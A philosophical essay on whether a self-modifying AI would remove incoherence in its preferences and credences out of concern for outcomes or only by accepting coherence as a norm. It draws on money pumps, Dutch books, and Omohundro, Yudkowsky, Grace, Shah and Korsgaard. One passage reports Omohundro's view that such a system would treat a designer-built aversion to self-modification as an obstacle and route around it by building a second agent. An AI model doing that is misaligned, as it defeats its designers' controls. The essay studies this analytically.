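# Whether an AI That Modifies Itself Toward Coherence Must Accept Rationality as a Norm

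## Incoherence, exploitation, and the difference between a motive and a norm

Some researchers, including Omohundro (2009) in *AGI-08 Talk*, predict that an AI system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find the inconsistencies among its preferences and beliefs and remove the ones that cause it losses. An agent is *coherent* when its attitudes fit together, which requires, for instance, that its preferences not run in a circle and that its degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. A *repair* is a change the agent makes to its own attitudes that removes an incoherence. The prediction rests on an older argument in decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice, that an incoherent agent can lose things it values and get nothing in return. That argument does not settle why the agent would respond by repairing itself. An *outcome-based motive* may be enough,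 meaning that the agent wants some results more than others and incoherence puts those results at risk. Or the agent may also need to accept coherence as a *norm*, treating it as binding much as people treat a promise. If the outcome-based motive is enough, the prediction covers nearly any capable system with goals. Otherwise it covers only systems that have acquired the norm.

### Preference, credence and expected utility

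An agent prefers A to B when it takes A to be more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. Economists often treat a preference as only a summary of what someone chooses, but most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take it to be a judgement that explains the choices. If preferences are only patterns in choices, a system that rewrites itself to stop making losing trades has thereby changed its preferences. If they are judgements, it can stop making those trades and keep its circular judgements. Talk of repairing preferences makes most sense if they are judgements.

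A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Coherent credences obey the probability axioms: no credence is negative, a logical certainty gets 1, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. So coherent credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1.

Utility measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent, and the *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability: EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … The utilities come from the agent's preferences over lotteries. Suppose an agent likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we assign Cardiff utility 1 and Amsterdam utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam,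 then Bangkok has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third option into both A and B leaves the agent's ranking of them as it was.
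- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when an observer can find utilities such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent need not calculate expected utility itself. The axioms are disputed. Many philosophers deny that rationality demands completeness, and people often violate independence, without seeming irrational, in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

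### The money pump and the Dutch book

An agent can form circular preferences through ordinary trade-offs. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). When the salaries are close, the academic chooses by rank, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the salary gap between A and C is large enough to outweigh rank, so the academic prefers C to A.

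Suppose an agent with these preferences starts with A and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. A trader offers C for A and a cent, and the agent accepts. It then accepts B for C and a cent, and finally A for B and a cent. It now holds A again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can start over. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less of something it values and no gain.

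An agent that looks ahead escapes this version. It can work out that once it holds B it will pay to get A back, so if it trades C for B, it will end up with A and three cents less than it started with. It prefers C to that outcome, so it stops after one trade, holding C, a cent poorer but better off by its own preferences than when it began.

Gustafsson grants the point and rearranges the offers. The agent again holds A and knows the whole schedule in advance. The trader first offers to go away for a cent. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take C, since it prefers C to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between A less a cent and B, and the agent prefers A even after losing the cent. So the same foresight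 that protected it from the simple pump leads it to pay, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose whatever happens. It exploits credences the way a money pump exploits preferences. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in some proposition p and credence 0.5 in not-p, and will buy or sell any bet at the price its credence implies. It values a ticket that returns 1.00 if p is true at 0.60, and a ticket that returns 1.00 if p is false at 0.50. If a bettor sells it both, the agent pays 1.10 and gets back 1.00, because exactly one ticket must win. If its credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor would instead buy both tickets from the agent for 0.90 and collect 1.00. If the two credences add up to s and each ticket returns S, the sure loss is S × |s − 1|, which is zero only when s is 1. The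 argument assumes that the agent prices each bet by its credence in that bet's proposition alone. An agent that computes expected utility from both credences at once can refuse the tickets.

An agent open to a money pump or a Dutch book is *exploitable*, but it won't necessarily lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the loss is certain only if someone offers the bets, the agent takes them and both sides settle. The agent may never meet a clever bettor, or may decline to bet. It may even profit. If a confused bettor bought both tickets from the agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5, the agent would collect 1.10 and pay out 1.00.

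For this reason many philosophers read the Dutch book as illustrating a different fault. Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 essay is the origin of the argument, mentioned the "cunning bettor" only in passing. His main complaint was that an incoherent agent's choices would depend on exactly how someone presented the options. The two tickets together guarantee a payout of 1.00, yet the agent will pay 1.10 for that same sum when it is split between them. On this reading the agent has the fault even if no bettor ever exploits it. But then it is much less clear why an agent that cares only about results would remove it.

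### What "requires a norm" can mean

The claim that self-repair requires a norm has at least three senses, and people who argue about it can easily talk past each other.

A system *accepts* coherence as a norm if it treats coherence as binding on itself, whether or not incoherence puts it at a disadvantage. This is a fact about the system's psychology, of the kind that researchers study in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), once a person adopts a norm, it guides what they do and serves as a standard for judging behaviour, and people often enforce it against others.

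Another is *being subject* to the norm. A driver who never saw the sign is still bound by the speed limit, and an agent may likewise be irrational for its incoherence whatever it thinks about coherence. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, distinguish incoherence from ordinary unreasonableness using the case of Tom, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. His belief that he is Superman goes against his evidence. His beliefs also cannot all be true, which is a different kind of fault. Tom's brother Tim also thinks he is Superman but believes, consistently, that he can fly. Tim has more beliefs that go against the evidence than Tom does, but Tim's beliefs fit together better. Fogal and Worsnip call this fitting together structural rationality, and they note that some philosophers deny it could be normative at all. Money-pump arguments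 are part of the same debate, since Gustafsson uses them to establish what rationality requires of an agent.

The norm may also belong to the person making the prediction, who uses it to interpret the agent's choices. An observer who sees an agent stake a prize on heads rather than tails will conclude that the agent thinks heads more likely. That inference assumes that the agent wants the prize and chooses what it believes is the better way to get it. Without this assumption, the agent might think tails more likely and be choosing badly. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory on such inferences. He proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, an observer can derive a single set of credences from them.

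Anyone who predicts repairs this way has to hold some things fixed about what the system wants and let the rest be incoherent. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) observes, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because some utility function ranks that history above every other. An observer who assumed perfect coherence and put no limits on what the agent might care about would therefore never find anything to repair. The academic who paid three times to get back the same contract would count as someone who wanted to make those payments. Even with some wants held fixed, the observer's reliance on coherence is no evidence that the system has any attitude to it.

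The main question is whether a system accepts rationality as a norm, because the prediction is about what the system would do. Being subject to a norm changes an agent's behaviour only if something in the agent responds to the norm, and how an observer tends to interpret the agent doesn't change its behaviour.

The choice of sense also determines how useful the prediction is to someone who thinks that no norms are true. Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, notes that members of the rationalist community, the online circle in which many discussions of AI risk began, often call themselves anti-realists, meaning they think there are no facts about what anyone should do. He finds this hard to reconcile with some of the community's core interests and positions, and compares its part in debates over the correct theory of rational choice to an atheist's enthusiasm for theology.

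Predicting self-repair need not involve the same tension. An anthropologist can predict that villagers will avoid a forbidden food without believing that the food is really forbidden. Similarly, an anti-realist can predict that a system which accepts coherence as a norm will make its credences coherent. The anti-realist can accept a prediction from outcome-based motives even more easily, since it mentions no norms. But the anti-realist can't say that a sufficiently intelligent system will see that incoherence is irrational and fix it for that reason, because on the anti-realist's view there is no such fact to see. If self-repair does turn out to require accepting the norm, the anti-realist must explain how the system came to accept it, and systems with different origins may not accept it.

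### A test of stakes

Outcome-based motives and accepted norms often lead to the same repair, so watching a system repair itself will not usually show which one is responsible. They lead to different choices when the stakes change. Let q be the agent's estimate of the chance that someone will exploit a given incoherence, L the loss if that happens, and c what the agent gives up to make the repair. An agent moved only by outcomes will make the repair when q × L is greater than c, provided it cannot prevent the loss by giving up less.

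The agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 loses a tenth of whatever each ticket returns. Suppose it puts the chance of meeting a cunning bettor at 1 in 100, and the repair would cost it 5. With tickets that return 1,000, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the agent should leave its credences alone. With tickets that return 10,000, the expected loss is 10, so the repair is worth making. If the chance of exploitation is zero, no ticket is large enough to justify the repair. An agent that accepts coherence as a norm would still feel some pull to make it, even though it would gain nothing.

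The philosophical argument and the prediction also differ on whether the likelihood of exploitation matters. Gustafsson holds that how likely an agent is to meet a money pump is irrelevant, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on its situation. His argument against circular preferences does not aim to show that they do any harm. That is a sensible position about what rationality requires, but the likelihood of exploitation is the most important factor in forecasting what an outcome-driven agent will do. AI Impacts takes that likelihood into account. For the prospect of exploitation to change an agent from within, something like four conditions must hold: the agent can detect its incoherence, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make it a priority, the possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. The resulting pressure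 may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

There is good evidence that people have motives of the other sort. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, argue that people comply with norms as an ultimate end, even when they have little to gain and are unlikely to be caught breaking the rule. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which 240 people played an investment game in groups of four. After each round, players could pay one unit to take three units away from anyone in their group. The groups changed every round and players stayed anonymous, so a player who punished a free-rider could expect no benefit from that person's later cooperation. Over six rounds, 84.3% of the players punished someone at least once, and 34.3% did so five times or more. The experiment concerns norms of fairness and doesn't suggest that people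 feel the same about the sum of their credences, but it is enough for the test because it shows that a motive can survive when the person acting no longer has a material stake.

The test has to use cases where the stakes are lowest, because an agent that accepts a norm will usually have outcome-based motives too, so its efforts may also rise with the stakes. Sripada and Stich allow that people sometimes break norms they accept because compliance is too burdensome. An agent's failure to repair a harmless incoherence is therefore better evidence that it doesn't accept the norm if it has noticed the incoherence and could easily repair it.

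A repair at zero stakes can also mislead by suggesting a norm where there is none. An agent that cannot tell which of its incoherences will matter later might fix every one that is easy to fix as insurance, which is an outcome-based motive. So the repair is evidence of a norm only if the agent itself estimates the stakes to be zero. Even then, the agent might just like being coherent, as some people like a tidy desk, in which case coherence is one more outcome it wants. An agent that accepts coherence as a norm should do more than repair itself, for example by criticizing other agents' incoherence. But the distinction between following a norm and wanting an outcome may not be sharp even in people. Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, finds no convincing case so far that norms draw on a distinct kind of motivation.

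A system's statements about coherence are weaker evidence than either. People say they accept norms they have not internalised, and a system could state that rational agents must have coherent credences while leaving its own at 0.6 and 0.5.

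## The view that caring about outcomes is enough

On the view that outcome-based motives are enough, an AI system that wants certain results would make itself more coherent because it sees that its incoherence wastes the means of getting them. In the same way, a driver gets a leaking fuel tank mended because the driver needs the fuel to go places. The system need not regard coherence as binding, or have any opinion about coherence at all.

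### Looking for flaws that nobody exploits yet

Omohundro's *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) gives the boldest version of the argument. It describes self-improving systems, a kind of program that nobody had yet built. Omohundro defined a self-improving system as one that has formal models of its own code, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on. It can watch itself run, reason about possible changes to itself and alter any part. He expected every sufficiently powerful AI with goals to try to become such a system, since improving itself makes all its later actions more effective.

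He then argued that these systems would want to be rational in the economist's sense, meaning they would act to maximize expected utility. An agent that doesn't will, in some situations, lose money, energy, space, time or matter without gaining anything it values. Because the loss is judged by the agent's own values, the argument doesn't appeal to norms. The agent may also fall short of a philosopher's standard of good reasoning, but its motive for becoming rational is that it otherwise gets less of what it wants.

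An agent can suffer this loss even without a cunning trader to exploit it. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without reaching a better situation. So an agent that wants to know how much it is likely to lose through an incoherence must count the resources it may waste by itself, as well as the chance that someone will exploit it.

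Competition also tends to make the surviving agents more rational. In a market, rivals can make money from someone's irrationalities, and in nature a species can gain by exploiting a competitor's irrational behaviour. But this pressure acts only on flaws that competitors are exploiting now, which Omohundro used to explain why people reason very well in situations that were common during human evolution and less well elsewhere. A system that studies its own structure can also find and remove flaws that have never harmed it. Omohundro concluded that such a system will have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities, as long as this is not "too expensive in terms of resources".

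Omohundro's economics also explains how a system would apply that condition. Decisions about its own program are economic decisions, so the system has to divide its resources between acting and thinking about how to act. It could think about its thinking forever, but it stops when acting has a higher expected utility than more thought. The same must be true of searching for incoherence. A system will keep searching only while it expects another hour of searching to save more resources than it uses. This seems to conflict with the claim in the 2008 talk that a self-improving system will consider every possible vulnerability, because considering them all would take enormous resources. Omohundro's reasoning supports a weaker forecast, that the system will remove the incoherences that are easy to find and likely to cause large losses. AI Impacts includes this limit in its reconstruction of the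 argument, in which advanced AI becomes coherent up to the point where more coherence isn't worth the resources it would take. That point is probably close enough to full coherence that people could not anticipate the inconsistencies that remain.

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on a single architecture, whether engineers start from neural networks, theorem provers or something else. He took this architecture from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. He also doubted that designers could easily prevent the convergence. If they gave a system a kind of revulsion to changing its own code, he expected it to treat the revulsion as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to do the modified computations. That seems hasty. A system that dislikes only the act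 of editing its code might well build the second agent, but one that dislikes becoming a different sort of system has a preference about outcomes, which the workaround would frustrate as much as the edit would.

In these talks Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He therefore assumes, without arguing for it, that such a system will care about outcomes. The rest of his argument follows from this definition, and critics have mostly challenged the definition.

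### Consistent prices from not wasting lives

Omohundro relied on the expected utility theorem to link incoherence to waste. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, built the same link from small examples in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He asked why anyone should expect an advanced AI to use probabilities and utilities when it would have no reason to care what is popular in textbooks. His answer starts from the idea of a *dominated strategy*, a plan that does worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

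His main example is Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million. Robert doesn't care about money at all. He wants to save as many lives as possible and counts every life equally. His options include:

- a dialysis machine for $100,000, which will save 3 lives (about $33,000 per life)
- a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny for $1,000,000, which will save 1 life
- training nurses in hygiene for $10,000, which will save an expected 100 lives ($100 per life)

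Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine. Paying for the transplant makes sense only if he is willing to pay at least $1,000,000 to save a life, but turning down the machine makes sense only if he is unwilling to pay $33,000 to save one. No single price per life justifies both choices. If he cancelled the transplant and bought the machine instead, he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left to spend on saving others.

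The same reasoning works in general. If no price fits Robert's choices, he must have accepted an option that costs *a* dollars per life and rejected one that costs less, *r* dollars per life. Moving *x* dollars from the accepted option to the rejected one would lose *x*/*a* lives and save *x*/*r*, which is more. So if Robert already saves as many lives as his budget allows, he can't make such a move, and some price must fit all his choices.

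This is exact only when he can divide the options finely enough. Yudkowsky notes that Robert would have to pass up a programme that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, or only $2,000 per life, because he can't afford it. And if he has $4 million left, he may have to spend it on saving 8 lives because the option that saves 15 costs $5 million. His choices then fit a single price per life only roughly, but he isn't wasting anything.

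Robert's consistent price per life is a by-product of wanting more people to live. He needn't have any attitude towards consistency, or even a price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are no options in between, his behaviour fits a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. Yudkowsky suggests that Robert might consider it taboo to put a price on a life, and might just keep rearranging the budget until he can't see how to save anyone else.

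A norm could even get in the way of good outcomes. Yudkowsky took the dilemma over Johnny's transplant from an experiment published in 2000, in which most subjects got angry at Robert just for considering the question. An administrator who shared their anger and refused on principle to weigh Johnny against a machine would miss the chance to save two more people.

The argument also applies to agents that care about several things and have no fixed exchange rate between them. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2. An observer can tell that she has done badly without knowing how much she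 likes oranges, as long as she prefers more apples to fewer. The argument doesn't require her to value an orange at any particular number of apples, since any consistent rate would have prevented the loss.

Yudkowsky extends the argument to credences with a variant of the Dutch book. An agent with credence 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails gives up an apple for 0.8 apples whichever way a coin lands, because it values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples.

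Allais's choices make a more interesting test, because many people stand by their answers. In Yudkowsky's version, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a coin toss added beforehand, so that half the time the player gets nothing.

Now the player faces a switch with two positions, which starts at A. If a coin lands tails, position A gives the certain $1 million and position B gives the 90% chance of $5 million. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing in either position. Before the toss, a player with the common preferences will pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, they will pay another penny to move it back, and they end up with $1 million minus two cents. If it lands heads, they win nothing and have lost a penny.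 Either way, they would have done better to leave the switch at A.

People sometimes defend these preferences by saying that they value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that someone might really value it, and that such a person doesn't fit the expected utility formalism. But that person would be putting a minute of comfort ahead of a chance at another $4 million. If an agent cares enough about how it feels while deciding, it has little reason to change, and the argument has much less force for it than for an agent like Robert, who cares almost entirely about what happens afterwards.

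Yudkowsky calls these examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and for the rigorous version he points to results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. He also says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. The examples add to Omohundro's argument by showing how a system could become coherent without aiming at it. Each time Robert moves some money, he sees only that the move saves more people, but once no such move is left, his spending is consistent.

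### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that, because any behaviour fits some utility function, we can predict almost nothing about what a system will do from its coherence alone. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, he starts with any policy, meaning a complete rule for what an agent does after each possible history. He then defines a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it doesn't. The policy scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less. Even a robot that only twitches therefore maximizes a utility function.

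The twitching robot maximizes expected utility without pursuing goals out in the world. So even if a very intelligent system will be coherent, and a coherent system maximizes expected utility, it doesn't follow that the system will pursue such goals. Shah was arguing only against inferring goals from intelligence. He treated whether people are likely to build systems that have goals as a separate question.

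Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, made two replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She first pointed out that coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others without ruling any out. Her second reply, which matters more for self-repair, is that a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, even though an observer can always invent a utility function that fits what it has done.

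Her example is a program called Assistant-Bot, which buys a gym membership for its user. It first offers $5 a week for a basic membership. It then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. Finally, it accepts a $1 weekly discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the morning classes, when the basic one would have cost $5.

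An observer could say that Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this sequence of events, or that it likes agreeing to things. Suppose instead that it wants the user to have a membership, prefers a better membership to a worse one, and wants the user to keep their money, but weighs these wants differently from one comparison to the next. Then it is giving away money for nothing, and since it prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change how it chooses. If its choices come from something like preferences, Grace says, the natural way to change them is to change the preferences.

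She illustrates the difference between behaviour and its causes with two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily spending time together. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. An incoherent system is like the second car, and a prediction about its future depends on the conflict inside it.

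But the analogy holds only if a machine's preferences are as easy to tell apart as two people in a car. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under Grace's essay that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to have the preferences that the theorems describe. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. One can prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Assistant-Bot might still reform despite this objection, but the prediction is clear only for systems in which researchers can identify something that plays the role of a preference. Grace concedes that it isn't obvious when an internal mechanism should count as one.

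Shah replied that the argument works if one assumes from the start that the agent cares about things, and that those things are fairly simple. He objected that people often left this assumption out. Grace then distinguished systems that *weakly* have goals, which are drawn towards some outcomes at least some of the time, from systems that *strongly* have goals, which pursue them consistently. She argued that incoherence gives a system that has goals weakly a reason to become one that has them strongly. Shah agreed that this argument made sense, though neither claimed to know how strong the effect is. He still doubted that every intelligent system has goals even weakly, and in 2021 he thought it questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

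So the two largely agree that caring about outcomes puts some pressure on a system to become coherent, and their remaining disagreement is about which systems care about outcomes.

Shah's construction also makes it harder to predict how an agent would repair itself. If every policy maximizes some utility function, an agent could in principle become coherent by coming to want whatever it already does. The person driving between Memphis, New York and Chicago could learn to love the drive, which would then no longer be a waste. Grace thinks this is unlikely. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. After reform, she expects it to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones, for example, rather than come to love a particular sequence of trades. She says this is a guess about how reform would work, but it fits the outcome-based picture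 well. An agent that wants to be in a better city can see how ending the circular drive would help it get there, while learning to enjoy the drive would not.

### The argument without an "ought"

Some people who find money pumps convincing read them as a kind of security engineering. An engineer can report that a lock will not keep burglars out for long without blaming the lock. On this reading, a money pump identifies a property that preferences need to withstand agents that would exploit them, but it doesn't determine which preferences anyone is allowed to have.

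This reading suits the outcome-based view, but it doesn't establish the view. That an incoherent agent would do badly among exploiters is a reason to expect fewer such agents to survive there. To predict that an agent will rewrite itself before anyone exploits it, one has to say something about the agent. The four conditions that AI Impacts gives for self-repair are a start. With the arguments of Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Grace added, the prediction is that a system with an incoherence will repair it if the following are all true:

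1. The system prefers some outcomes to others, and tends to do what it expects will bring about the ones it prefers.
2. It models itself well enough to find the incoherence and to predict the choices that the incoherence will lead it to make.
3. It foresees that those choices will, or may, cost it something it wants.
4. It is able to change the preferences or credences responsible.
5. It expects the change to be worth its cost, and expects to do no better by preventing the loss in some other way.

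None of these premises contains an "ought". The first comes closest, since philosophers often treat taking the means to one's ends as a requirement of rationality. But here the premise only describes how the system selects actions. A chess program picks the moves it rates as most likely to win, and it doesn't need to believe that it ought to win or to pick good moves.

Having preferences over outcomes and having a good model of oneself are facts about the system's psychology. Foreseeing a loss is partly psychological too, because it is a belief, but the environment determines whether the belief is true, since the system will lose something only if it meets exploiters or has ways of wasting its own resources. The system's ability to change itself depends on how engineers built it and what access its operators allow. Whether a change is worth making depends on how much the system wants what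 it stands to lose and on the resources the change would take in that environment, such as computing time.

A system therefore responds to the losses it expects, whether or not they would happen. It may repair credences that nobody would have exploited if it wrongly believes that bettors are out to exploit it, and it will leave exploitable credences alone if it wrongly believes that it is safe. Markets and evolution, by contrast, require actual losses but no foresight. Grace lists them as separate routes to coherence. The people or processes that produce an agent may favour coherent designs, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. An agent can become coherent by either route without satisfying the premises about self-knowledge and self-change.

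The premise about cost has a difficulty that Grace mentions in a footnote. She doubts that a truly incoherent agent must want to reform by its own standards. Robert could see each change to his budget as an improvement because his aim of saving lives was coherent all along and only his spending was inconsistent.

People provide some evidence that the pressure toward coherence may be weaker than the prediction suggests. They have preferences over outcomes and can often see their own inconsistencies, yet, as Grace observes, hundreds of thousands of years have not made them coherent. They are still "insistently incoherent" about Allais's choices. An advocate of the outcome-based view can answer that people hardly ever meet anyone with a switch like Yudkowsky's and can't simply edit their preferences, so the expected loss from incoherence is small and repairing it is hard. Grace similarly notes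 that how hard it is depends on the machinery an agent has for reforming itself. A system that could easily rewrite its preferences might repair incoherences that people have always lived with.

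## The view that the system must accept coherence as binding

The outcome-based prediction assumes a system that tends to do whatever it expects will bring about the outcomes it prefers. Some philosophers would object that this tendency is not yet the pursuit of a goal. They think an agent that takes a step because it serves a goal is following a rule, and that wanting the goal doesn't explain why the agent follows the rule. Others think coherence binds an agent whatever it wants, so an agent that considers only results misses what is wrong with being incoherent. If either group is right about what motivates agents, a system that cares only about outcomes could see that an incoherence makes the outcomes it prefers less likely and still not correct it.

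### Korsgaard on means and ends

Most philosophers agree that practical reason requires people to take the means to their ends, and disagree only about whether it requires anything more, such as morality or prudence. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard (2008) asks where this supposedly modest requirement gets its authority. She rejects two other answers before giving one in the tradition of Immanuel Kant.

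Empiricists, who follow David Hume, say that wanting an end and believing that something is a means to it cause a person to be motivated to take that means. Korsgaard objects that this can't explain how the principle of taking the means to our ends guides anyone, because a principle can guide people only if they are able to break it. In one of her examples, Howard, who is in his thirties, needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but he refuses because he has a horror of injections. If his ends are just whatever motivates him most, then his end is to avoid the injections, and he is pursuing it efficiently. We therefore can't say, as we would like to, that he is failing to take the means to something he wants. Whatever he did, we could find an end that his action served.

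Shah's example of the twitching robot raised the same difficulty for an observer, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Korsgaard raises it for the agent itself. To repair itself, an agent must be able to fall short of its own standards, but an agent with only tendencies of varying strength seems to have no standards.

Rationalists say that the instrumental principle is a truth about what agents ought to do. Korsgaard objects that they can't explain how the principle motivates us, because someone could know such a truth and remain unmoved. She argues that the principle's authority comes from the agent's autonomy. On her account, willing an end, unlike merely wanting it, means committing oneself to bringing it about, and that commitment already includes taking the means. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, calls this a normative interpretation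 of choice, because on Korsgaard's account an agent that chooses an end thereby accepts a principle. Korsgaard also argues that nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless some ends are themselves required.

Korsgaard's account gives the norm theorist a good argument about repair. The preferences of the driver who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago explain each leg equally well and provide no basis for calling any leg a mistake. If the driver has also committed to reaching a better city and staying there, the third leg breaks that commitment, and the driver has a standard for correcting it.

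R. Jay Wallace accepts that choosing is more than having a strong desire, but he doubts that it always involves endorsing a principle. People can be clever in pursuing ends they disapprove of. Someone who has resolved to give up smoking may still work out which shop is open and take the shorter route there to buy cigarettes. Wallace thinks the pressure to take the means to one's ends comes from the need for consistent beliefs. Suppose I intend to catch an early train, which involves believing that I can. I also believe that I can catch it only if I intend to set an alarm, and I know that I don't intend to. My beliefs now conflict. If Wallace is right, even the ordinary pursuit of goals depends partly on a tendency to keep one's beliefs consistent, so the outcome-based view already presupposes a little coherence.

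### Broome's requirements

According to John Broome's *Is rationality normative?* (2007), rationality requires, for example, that you not have contradictory beliefs and that you intend whatever you believe is a necessary means to an end you intend. Daoust (2020) gives a version for credences, which requires anyone with credence x in a proposition to have credence 1 − x in its negation. An agent with credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.5 in its negation violates this requirement whether or not anyone is there to exploit it through bets.

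Outcomes are arguably a poor test of whether an agent accepts coherence as binding. An agent that corrects its credences only when it expects to bet on them resembles a driver who stops at red lights only when the police are nearby. The driver may have a perfect record on heavily policed roads, but we wouldn't say they accept the rule.

A requirement can apply to people regardless of what they want and still give them no reason to comply. Way's *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality* contrasts morality and prudence, which are normative, with etiquette and freemasonry, which are not. A lodge's rules apply even to members who don't care about them, but a member may reasonably ask why he should follow them. Broome likewise asks whether the fact that rationality requires you to do something is a reason for you to do it. In 2007 he could find no satisfactory argument that it is. His comment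 on the philosopher Joseph Raz, *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, calls it an open question whether the requirements of rationality are normative. According to Daoust, by 2013 Broome was convinced that they are but still had no satisfactory argument for it.

Broome (2005), in *Does rationality give us reasons?*, grants that we plausibly ought to have the faculty of rationality because it helps us get what we need. But it doesn't follow that we have a reason to do each particular thing that rationality requires. Similarly, you can have a good reason to own a smoke alarm without having a reason to leave the house every time burnt toast sets it off.

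The difference between having a faculty and doing what it calls for also affects the test of stakes. A system that cares only about outcomes might install a general routine for correcting errors in its credences, because deciding case by case which ones matter would take longer. The routine would also correct harmless errors, but those corrections, like repairs made as insurance, would not show that the system accepted a norm.

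The wording of the requirements also affects what we can forecast. Way's *Reasons and Rationality* formulates one of them as a ban on the combination of intending each of two things and believing that you can't do both. No single attitude violates the requirement, so an agent can comply by dropping either intention or by finding out that it can do both. Likewise, the agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 can comply by moving to 0.6 and 0.4, to 0.5 and 0.5, or to 0.01 and 0.99. So if we knew that a system accepted the norm, we could predict that its credences would end up adding up to 1, but not what they would be.

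Broome's requirement to intend the means to one's ends applies only if one believes the means will not come about otherwise. In his example, a woman who needs to be awake at 6.00 can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake then, if she expects to be awake anyway. Similarly, a system that accepted the norm could regard an incoherence as a fault without intending to repair it, if it expected its developers to remove it in the next round of training.

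### What a further rule can add

Someone forecasting a system's behaviour could accept Korsgaard's whole account of guidance and reply that the forecast doesn't depend on it. If the system reliably takes the means to the outcomes it prefers, it will make the repairs to itself that serve those outcomes, whether we describe it as following a principle or as merely having a causal disposition. Engineers can build the disposition without settling what gives the principle its authority.

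The driver who has no standard by which any leg of the trip is a mistake is still a problem for this reply. A machine can get such a standard from one disposition that corrects another. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. It scored each position in two ways, with a quick formula and by searching several moves ahead. When the two scores disagreed, the program adjusted the formula to bring its score closer to the search result. It reduced a conflict between two of its own evaluations without having any opinion about how it ought to evaluate positions.

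A Kantian could correctly point out that Samuel supplied the standard when he decided that the search should take precedence, so a forecaster has to know what in a system determines which of two conflicting attitudes gives way. But Samuel's program didn't need a view about this, because it was enough that Samuel had one.

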